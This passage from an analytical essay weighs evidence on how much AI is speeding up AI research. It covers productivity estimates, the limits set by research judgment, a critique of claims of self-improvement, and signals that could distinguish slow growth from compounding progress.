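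Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time on code and that AI hasn't helped with anything else. In the simplest economic model, where code and other work matter equally, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Kwa finds that, over a wide range of assumptions, the answer hardly depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, they would not have written eight times as much of it, because even putting all their time into the other work would only have doubled it, which would have given them a use for only twice as much code.

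That reasoning holds only if the code is worth writing. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The eightfold increase would then shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the boost to researchers to about 1.6 times.

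Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This is far below Cotra's ten, but Kwa's estimate covers only the help people get with code in the spring, while Cotra's covers everything AI does for them in the autumn. Kwa's estimate is close to the boost of 2.6 to 3.2 that Cotra's method gives when starting from METR's figure of 1.4. The public evidence is consistent with a moderate speed-up from moderately helpful AI, and Cotra's larger numbers depend more heavily on evidence that Anthropic has kept secret.

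### Research judgment

Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", as Kwa notes. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Both statements fit the results of tests by Epoch AI and METR. In Epoch AI's work tests, models stuck with their first attempt and missed the important findings. None of the evaluations models designed in METR's tests was useful.

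AI's poor judgment may put a low limit on how much it can speed up research. If researchers spend a fifth of their time deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and AI can't speed that up, they can work at most five times as fast, which rules out Cotra's tenfold boost. For her figure to be right, AI must already be helping with judgment, or researchers must need less of it than they used to.

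AI systems might need less judgment to do AI research, because when an experiment gives a clear score overnight, a company can try a hundred ideas instead of choosing the best three. Clear scores are more common in AI research than in most sciences. But a hundred experiments use far more computing power than three, so trial and error makes up for poor judgment only as long as the company has enough chips.

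Naam sees a slower trend in practical work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in real use inside the company grew much more slowly than popular forecasts had predicted. These data cover only four months and come from a different company than Anthropic. Still, if AI were already greatly speeding up its own progress, we would expect to see signs of it in a leading company's everyday research as well as in benchmark scores.

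### Improving the parts and sustaining the whole

The mathematician Klainerman argued in October 2026 that people are mistaking progress on parts of the problem for progress on the whole. He accepts that some systems improve themselves in a sense:

- AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning method that people had designed and that stayed fixed.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a coding agent, tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and can thereby get better at making further changes.
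- AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms, including some for training the language model it runs on.

None of these comes close to a process that keeps speeding itself up without people. Klainerman compares the problem to creating life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but they can't get them to sustain one another. A reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. In one experiment he mentions, adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield of lipids, the fatty molecules in cell membranes.

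The comparison is a good warning against adding up separate successes. An AI that writes code ten times as fast may only create a longer queue for the people who check the code. But chemists trying to make life have to assemble a self-sustaining system from nonliving parts, while AI companies start with a research process that already works. They can hand it over to machines one task at a time and undo any change that doesn't help.

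Klainerman is right that nobody has demonstrated autonomous self-improvement, but progress in AI could start to compound well before AI can improve itself without people. If human researchers set the direction and AI does most of the work, better AI can still speed up the search for better AI, unless the researchers' own share of the work holds back the rest.

His other argument is that optimization can find surprising things within a given space of possibilities, but great advances change that space. Training improves a system by some measure that people have chosen, such as how well it predicts the next word. He asks what measure would have led to algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics, and what small steps lead from Newton's physics to general relativity. He therefore expects that, for the foreseeable future, major improvements in AI that need new ideas will come from humans.

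The strongest reply, which builds on Chalmers's point about evolution, is that an objective can lead to a discovery without specifying it. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced the brains that invented algebra. But that took an immense amount of time, so the example gives no reason to expect the same from AI soon.

It's also unclear how many new concepts an explosion would need. AI might become far more capable through thousands of ordinary improvements that a computer can test. If those run out early, progress will depend on the kind of idea Klainerman has in mind, which he may well be right that people will have to supply.

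### What would tell the two apart

As Cotra points out, ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. If that help doubled the pace and then stopped growing, the pace would drift back down. The pace could therefore follow at least three paths. The table illustrates them with made-up figures for the pace in each half-year, as a multiple of the pace before October 2025.

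| | AI's help stops growing | AI's help keeps up with harder ideas | Progress compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 2 | 6.75 |
| Progress in two years, at the old pace | 3.2 years | 4 years | 8.1 years |

At first, the difference between the paths is small compared with the measurement error. METR needed a year of data to get an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a pace of 3 in the second half-year would be hard to distinguish from a pace of 2. By the end of 2028, the paces would be 6.75 and 2, which should be easy to tell apart.

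Some other observations over the next two years would help:

- **The boost from each new model.** Under compounding, each model should speed up research by at least as much again as the one before. A company can test this by giving some teams the new model a few weeks before others and comparing what they achieve with the same number of chips.
- **Progress for a fixed amount of computing power.** If scores rise only when companies build bigger models, AI's help isn't driving the rise. If the cost of reaching a given score falls faster every quarter, it may be.
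- **Work that is hard to score.** If models become good at choosing research questions, one of the main reasons to expect a limit will disappear. If they go on improving only at tasks with clear answers, benchmark trends will exaggerate how close they are to running research.
- **Other companies.** Anthropic's rivals have models nearly as good as its own, so if AI is behind the acceleration, their progress should speed up too. If only Anthropic's pace rises, something particular to that company, or to its index, is a more likely explanation.
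- **The time between generations.** Shorter gaps between models would be a sign of compounding, provided that each new model is still a large improvement.

Companies already hold most of this information. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, covers how the company's researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run, and the company's results on its own version of Epoch's index. If Anthropic released the same measurements, outsiders could compare the two companies without seeing their methods.

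A deliberate slowdown would make the pace of AI progress harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, while METR was still working in the company. If AI companies agreed to slow down, models' scores would rise more slowly even if AI could have made them rise much faster. Only tests of how much each new model helps researchers would show whether it could have.
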